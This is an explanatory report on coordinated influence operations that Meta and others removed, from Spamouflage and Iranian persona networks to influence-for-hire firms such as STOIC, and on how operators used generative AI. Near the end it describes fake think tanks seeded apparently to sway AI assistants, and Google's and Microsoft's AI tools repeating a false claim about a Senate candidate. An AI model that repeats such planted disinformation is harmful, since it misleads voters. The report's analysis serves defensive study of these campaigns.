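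To find out how the 200 accounts had fared, Darren Linvill of Clemson searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. One hashtag may not lead to all 200 accounts, so he could have missed some that did better. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views within five days. Gleicher warned about this kind of exaggeration in 2020, though in this case it did not come from the operators.

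OpenAI (2026) had exposed a similar campaign in June and thought the operators probably worked on a social media team at a private Chinese technology company. DiResta, who thinks the two networks may overlap, added that the company worked for provincial-level government clients. OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond the operators' own accounts.

### Gleicher's early Iranian cases

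Gleicher wrote about Iran more often than about China, and the Iranian networks he described had followings of vastly different sizes. In *Taking Down More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, Gleicher (2018) reported that Facebook had removed 652 Pages, groups and accounts aimed at the Middle East, Latin America, Britain and the United States. Some belonged to "Liberty Front Press", the network FireEye had warned Facebook about.

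In October 2018 he announced 82 more removals in *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Iran* (2018). The operators had posed as American and British citizens and posted about race, immigration and opposition to Trump. The Algemeiner's *Facebook Removes Fake Accounts Tied to Iran That Lured Over 1 Million* (2018) reported that more than a million accounts had followed them, and that most of the targets were American liberals. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* described Iranian narratives buried in divisive content, and noted that Facebook had found no ties to the Iranian government. Gleicher told Kerner, a technology journalist, that Facebook had gone "from detection to disruption in the course of a week".

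This network had almost twice Spamouflage's following with less than a hundredth as many accounts, Pages and groups, though again the published figures do not show how many of the followers were real.

In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Iran*, Gleicher (2019) described localized operations directed from Iran, some of which reused Iranian state media content. They worked in 26 countries and hosted eight events, though Gleicher said Facebook could not verify whether the events had taken place. Fortune (2019) noted that he did not say who had ordered the campaigns. In May, after another tip from FireEye, Facebook removed 97 accounts, Pages and groups. About 21,000 accounts had followed the Pages, according to Facebook's *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Iran* (2019).

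By 2020 the company was willing to tie one network to Iran's state media. Gleicher said its operators had posed as independent news sites and charities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Facebook Says it Dismantles Disinformation Network Tied to Iran's State Media*. The same article described an earlier Tehran-based operation that used similar tactics. That operation ran more than 70 fake local news sites and once tricked Pakistan's defense minister into making a nuclear threat against Israel.

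### More believable people

Later Iranian operators put more work into individual identities. In 2023 some ran a fake conservative American news outlet that occasionally criticized Iran on other platforms. In 2024 Meta removed an Iranian network that posted in Hebrew. SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks* reported that in 2025 Meta removed another Iranian network, which used fake female journalists to reach people in Azerbaijan and Turkey.

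The network Meta announced in March 2026 used the method most patiently. The operators began on X in 2024 and expanded to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025. Their characters included a political scientist, a women's rights activist and a satirical cartoonist, each with a detailed backstory. They befriended English-speaking Americans and only gradually introduced criticism of Israel and US policy, while a second layer of accounts boosted their posts. Agranovich told reporters that such operators "often try to build credibility first". Meta caught the network in late 2025, partly through links to earlier Iranian operations. By then about 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram personas, but The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026) reported minimal engagement from real users.

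Meta's August 2026 report described three more Iranian networks. One used invented nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates to reach people in Nigeria, South Africa and other African countries, and posted in real activists' Facebook groups. Azerbaijanis in Iran ran another, and built separate news brands for different topics, including one that criticized the EU and one that posted religious content. They avoided openly pro-Iranian framing and kept reserve accounts in case Meta removed the main ones. The third network's accounts posed as Americans.

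| Network | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Followers | Meta's description of its audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamouflage, 2023 | 8,688 | 560,000 on Facebook, 870 on Instagram | no substantial authentic engagement |
| Turkey and Iran, aimed at Turkey, 2023 | 50 | 11,000 on Facebook, 17,000 on Instagram | removed before it could build an audience |
| Iran, aimed at the US, March 2026 | about 300 | 41,000 on Instagram | minimal engagement |
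| Iran, aimed at Africa, August 2026 | 48 | 12,800 on Facebook, 4,200 on Instagram | none given |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan, August 2026 | 118 | 23,600 on Facebook, 77,200 on Instagram | none given |
| Iran, aimed at the US, August 2026 | 35 | 79,400 on Instagram | "meaningful but limited" engagement |

### The American meme accounts

The third network had only four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. Its operators invented activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and used them to run political meme accounts. The memes attacked Republicans and dealt with immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The operators connected only through American and Canadian servers to hide their location.

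Once the accounts had a following, the operators tried to reach a larger audience through real public figures and news outlets. They tagged journalists and politicians in their posts, and sent direct messages to prominent political figures and news outlets proposing to make content together. Even one acceptance would have put their material in front of people who trusted the real partner. None of these approaches worked, according to a Meta spokesperson cited in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

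The spokesperson also described the network's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited", which is very different from how Meta usually describes such networks. Gleicher is not known to have commented on this network or the one announced in March.

### Does "little engagement" fit Iran?

Meta gave a reason to dismiss Spamouflage's followers, who were in the wrong countries and followed Pages that the operators had apparently bought. It has given no such reason for the Iranian meme accounts, which averaged about 2,600 followers per Instagram account, against 58 for Spamouflage. Some of those followers may still be fake. The operators of the Azerbaijan network, for instance, used clusters of fake accounts to make their own posts look popular. But people do follow meme accounts, and the spokesperson who called the engagement meaningful probably didn't believe the audience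 was mostly bots.

Meta said in 2023 that it had removed the network aimed at Turkey before the network could build an audience, although 11,000 accounts followed its Pages and 17,000 followed its Instagram accounts. Either Meta knew that most of these followers were fake or it sets a high bar for what counts as an audience, but it did not say which.

Some outside evidence comes from Twitter, which gave researchers the posts of three Chinese and three Iranian networks that had targeted the 2022 US midterms. DiResta and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory and DFRLab found that about 84% of the 705,864 tweets had received no likes. That supports the general picture of failure, although the figure combines the two countries. The researchers also found that one of the Iranian networks did get some pickup, and they noticed a few Iranian accounts on Reddit endorsing left-wing candidates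 in lower-level races.

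## STOIC, other influence firms and what AI changed

Some companies run influence operations for paying clients, a practice called influence-for-hire. The client gets ready-made accounts, people to write posts for them, and deniability, because investigators who trace the accounts often find the company but not the client.

The accounts may come from another business, an account farm, which collects or creates profiles in bulk and sells them. In August 2026 Meta described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to store until they looked established. That case concerned fraud, but influence operators buy from account farms too.

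Clients of influence firms may not get what they pay for. Meta warned in its November 2023 threat report, which Gleicher co-wrote, that these firms routinely exaggerate their effectiveness. Some buy fake engagement to make their work look popular, and others advertise the latest technology without evidence that it helps.

### Archimedes Group and Panda

One firm did gather a large following. On May 16, 2019, Facebook removed a network it linked in part to Archimedes Group, which DFRLab's *Inauthentic Israeli Facebook Assets Target the World* described as an Israeli political marketing firm. Gleicher's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel* (2019) listed 65 Facebook accounts, 161 Pages, 23 groups and four Instagram accounts. The operators focused mainly on six African countries, including Nigeria, Senegal and Tunisia. They posed as locals and local news organizations and published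 supposed leaks about politicians.

About 2.8 million accounts followed the Pages, five times Spamouflage's following. The operators had spent around $812,000 on ads, starting in December 2012, more than six years before the takedown.

Inkyfada, a Tunisian news site, counted more than a million likes, comments and shares on 359 posts from the Tunisian Pages, and nearly eight million views of 36 videos. Engagement was high enough to suggest that the operators had paid to promote much of the material. A Page called "Everything but Chahed", aimed at Tunisia's prime minister, was running three ad campaigns on the day Facebook removed it. Fake accounts may have supplied some of the interactions, but the network probably still had a real audience. Gleicher did not say in his post whether it had any effect.

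Gleicher said Facebook banned the whole company and sent it a cease-and-desist letter because it was "primarily organized to conduct deceptive behavior", according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Stops Israel-Based Operation to Disrupt International Elections*. He would not speculate about whether its motives were commercial or political, and his post named no client.

Facebook got further that December with a network in the country of Georgia. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, linked it to both an advertising agency, Panda, and the government led by the Georgian Dream party, so hiring an agency had not hidden the government's role. The Pages impersonated news organizations, political parties and activist groups, and about 442,300 accounts followed them. Facebook announced only in July 2021 that it had banned Panda.

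### STOIC

STOIC, a political marketing and business intelligence firm in Tel Aviv, is better known than Archimedes but built a far smaller following. In May 2024 Meta reported removing 510 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages, one group and 32 Instagram accounts that it linked to the firm. The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens in the United States and Canada. They called for the release of hostages held in Gaza, praised Israel's military, and criticized the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Some claimed that "radical Islam" threatened liberal values in Canada.

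About 500 accounts followed the Pages and 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts. The operators relied more on commenting under posts by news organizations, public figures and US lawmakers, and their comments linked to their own websites. Meta thought AI had probably written some of the comments. Many were unrelated to the post, a pattern Meta had seen before in spam and unsophisticated operations.

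Real users often replied that the comments were propaganda. Meta also said it had removed the network before it could gain engagement among authentic communities. That seems inconsistent with the replies, which were engagement by real people, although not the kind a client would want. Follower counts are a poor measure of the network's reach, because anyone reading a lawmaker's Page could have seen the comments.

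Meta's automated systems had been disabling many of the accounts before the investigation began, and the operators kept replacing them, probably from account farms. The operators also appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Meta began investigating the network only after DFRLab published research on related accounts on X.

Meta banned STOIC and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. A day later, OpenAI took similar action against accounts the operation had used to generate content. Meta did not name any client in its report. The report's five authors include Agranovich, who also spoke to reporters about the findings, but not Gleicher.

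### How Meta's judgment of AI developed

Gleicher had given an early version of Meta's argument about AI in December 2019, when Facebook removed a network built around The BL, a pro-Trump media outlet. Some of the network's fake American accounts had profile photos made by a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a kind of AI that learns from photographs to produce realistic faces of people who do not exist. DFRLab and Graphika called this the first large-scale use of such faces they knew of.

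About 55 million accounts followed the network's Pages. The vast majority of them were outside the United States, although most of the network's material was about American politics. It spent almost $9.5 million on ads. Gleicher linked it to the US-based Epoch Media Group and to people in Vietnam working for the company, which denied the connection.

Gleicher said in The New York Times' *Facebook Discovers Fakes That Show Evolution of Disinformation* (2019) that the fake faces had not made the accounts harder for automated systems to detect, because those systems look at patterns of behavior among accounts. Nimmo, then at Graphika, similarly said that hiding a network takes much more than new profile pictures.

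The fact-checking site Snopes, however, reported in *If Facebook Is Dealing with Deceptive ‘BL’ Network, It’s Not Working* (2019) that it had followed The BL since October, and that the outlet was still building groups run by fake profiles a week before the takedown. Facebook answered that its systems had already identified many of the accounts, according to East Idaho News' *Now fake Facebook accounts are using fake faces*. Gleicher said the investigation had begun in July. Snopes and Facebook could both be right, because a system can delete fake profiles one at a time while the network that uses them keeps growing.

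By 2022 more than two thirds of the networks Meta removed had accounts with probable GAN photos. The November 2023 report devoted a chapter to generative AI, and is the fullest statement on the subject that carries Gleicher's name. Its examples went beyond photos:

- A fake video of President Zelenskyy circulated in early 2022, though Meta did not connect it to a known network on its services.
- Spamouflage used AI-generated newsreaders, and probably AI-generated audio in a campaign aimed at Canada.

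Meta judged the known uses of AI "limited and not very effective". The chapter's main argument was that operators have to acquire, disguise and coordinate accounts before posting anything. Each step can leave traces, which a better picture or a more fluent post does not remove. AI images had sometimes even helped researchers find a network. The chapter also predicted trouble from volume, since AI could help operators write quickly for people whose language and culture they did not know.

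Meta's later reports reached the same conclusion but gave more examples of AI use. In May 2024 Meta had seen no new AI tactic that would stop it from disrupting networks, and that August it found "only incremental" gains for operators. By December 2025 it was reporting that many of the networks it disrupted were at least testing AI. One network from India had used it for profile pictures, biographies, images, captions and comments. Operators no longer needed cartoonists, designers or translators, but Meta had not yet seen AI bring a "step change" in their ability to avoid detection.

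That December report also acknowledged that AI removes the language mistakes that help people recognize a scam. Meta's investigators had never relied on behavior alone, and such mistakes had also helped them connect the parts of Spamouflage. An operator with a current language model can avoid those mistakes, which weakens some of the evidence investigators used beyond behavior.

Before August 2026, the AI case that Meta described at greatest length was a network it attributed in March 2026 to the public relations wing of Pakistan's military. The operators posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province with a separatist movement, and promoted national unity. They used AI to identify targets, write in English and Urdu, build a website, and create photorealistic "journalists" for video interviews. For some profiles, they still stole photos of real people in regional dress. About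 64,000 accounts followed the network's Pages. Information from another technology company led Meta to investigate.

### The three trends of August 2026

In August 2026 Meta said that every influence network in its new report had used some form of generative AI. One generated profile photo was enough for a network to count, and the report's summaries of the French and Spanish network and of one Russian network do not mention AI. Still, Meta called the change from a year earlier meaningful and grouped what it had seen into three trends.

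A **synthetic persona** is a fictitious person whose photo, biography, posts or videos are made with AI. Operators used to generate only the face, but a Russian network aimed mainly at France invented a whole institution, the "International Burke Institute", which posed as an academic body in Israel. It published a "Burke Sovereignty Index" that purported to measure how independent each country was. The network used the index to argue that some countries were losing their sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the EU. The institute's invented analysts, investigative journalists and former officials had AI-generated photos and spoke to the camera in Instagram videos. The operators also uploaded research papers by fictitious authors to real academic hosting sites.

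This work attracted about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram, for $6,400 in advertising. It failed on Meta's services, but the papers may have been meant for readers elsewhere, whom these follower counts don't include.

**Automated production.** A commercial operation in Israel connected its fake accounts to an AI model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. It set up Instagram accounts and Pages that posed as local news sources, religious organizations and activists. Clusters of automated accounts then left AI-written comments on their posts to make the posts look popular and reach more people. The operators called this method "Mother-Child". The comments were relevant to the posts, unlike many of STOIC's comments two years earlier.

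Meta believes the operation had several clients but did not name them or the firm. Before France's 2026 municipal elections, the operators attacked candidates and spread claims about the country's "Islamization". They also posted partisan material in Togo and Gabon, criticized the governments of Iran and Angola, ran anti-immigrant campaigns in Britain and Australia, and aimed a few bots at New York's mayoral race.

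| Firm and year of report | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Followers | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archimedes Group, 2019 | 253 | 2.8 million on Facebook, 920 on Instagram | about $812,000 |
| Panda, 2019 | 418 | 442,300 on Facebook, 2,100 on Instagram | under $316,000 |
| STOIC, 2024 | 554 | 500 on Facebook, 2,000 on Instagram | none given |
| Unnamed Israeli operation, 2026 | 1,263 | 32,500 on Facebook, 248,000 on Instagram | about $100 |

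The Israeli operation of 2026 gathered its following with almost no advertising. The operators could have bought followers, as STOIC did, so the AI comments may not be what attracted them. At most about 1,300 of the 248,000 Instagram followers could have been accounts that Meta removed. Meta did not say how many of the rest were real, or whether the operation had found an audience.

Meta found AI-generated video in Russian and Iranian networks and in influence firms' work. ANO Dialog's Armenian network made videos whose characters matched the accounts' profile photos, which would once have taken considerable manual effort. Meta said forensic analysis could still identify most of the AI videos it reviewed. This helps investigators more than Instagram users, who don't run such analysis on what they watch.

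### Does detection by behavior still work?

In August 2026, Meta said it had identified the networks through behavior, technical indicators and the connections between accounts, all of which are hard to hide completely, even with AI. The Israeli operation is good evidence for this. Meta found it through its own investigation and identified more than 1,200 linked accounts despite their fluent comments.

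Meta can count only the networks it finds. If AI helped some operators avoid detection altogether, they would be missing from the report. Successful takedowns therefore don't show whether Meta is catching nearly all the networks or half of them.

Meta found the Burke network after reviewing information from OpenAI, so as far as the report shows, Meta's own systems did not detect it first. Meta may well have used behavioral evidence to map the network once it knew where to look, but that is easier than detecting it. Of the report's nine other case studies outside the Doppelganger group, three credit Meta's own investigations, one credits OpenAI, and five do not explain how the inquiry began.

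Tips from AI companies also depend on which model the operators choose. OpenAI can notice a campaign that uses its models, but nobody keeps a comparable record when operators run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. In December 2025 Meta noted that operators often divide their work among several companies' models, which leaves each company with only a fragment to judge. The US government is another source of leads, but Jackson, introducing the podcast made with Hendrix, said it may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations.

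Meta could make its claim easier to test by reporting, for every network, who first noticed it and how long it had been running. The partial evidence on duration is mixed. Meta says it catches these operations early in their development, but its March 2026 report included an Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan that had been active since 2022.

DiResta's October 2026 analysis of generative and agentic AI describes work that Meta could not see. Iranian state propagandists had used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, had used it to mass-produce articles. Such planning leaves no trace on Facebook. DiResta thinks generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, though not necessarily their influence. This is compatible with Meta's low estimates of engagement,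 but it does not support the idea that Meta finds most of the networks.

Agentic AI systems, which plan and carry out multiple steps by themselves, could hinder behavioral detection more than better writing has. Spamouflage's operators gave themselves away partly because they all stopped for lunch at the same time. An agent could give every fake account its own hours, friends and interests. In August 2026 Meta had not seen operators use agents extensively at scale, but it warned that the defenders' advantage was "likely not indefinite".

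Some accounts on X seem to be moving in that direction. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compared pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts from 2024 to 2026 and reported that they were behaving more like humans, partly to avoid bot detection. This suggests that operators have understood what the platforms are looking for. The company, which sells this sort of analysis, found the accounts with its own machine learning model, so its results do not show that such accounts are undetectable.

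Some operators may not need social media accounts for long, or at all. Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, described how a marketing firm working for Israel's government invented an American think tank, the "Hanover Institute for Public Policy". The firm published over 100 unsigned reports under that name in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. The Burke Institute's invented research papers could serve the same purpose, though Meta did not say this was the aim.

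A case from the US midterms shows that false material can get into chatbots' answers. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* linked the video to Russia and reported that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its claims. Meta could remove every account that shared such a video without changing those chatbots' answers to voters.
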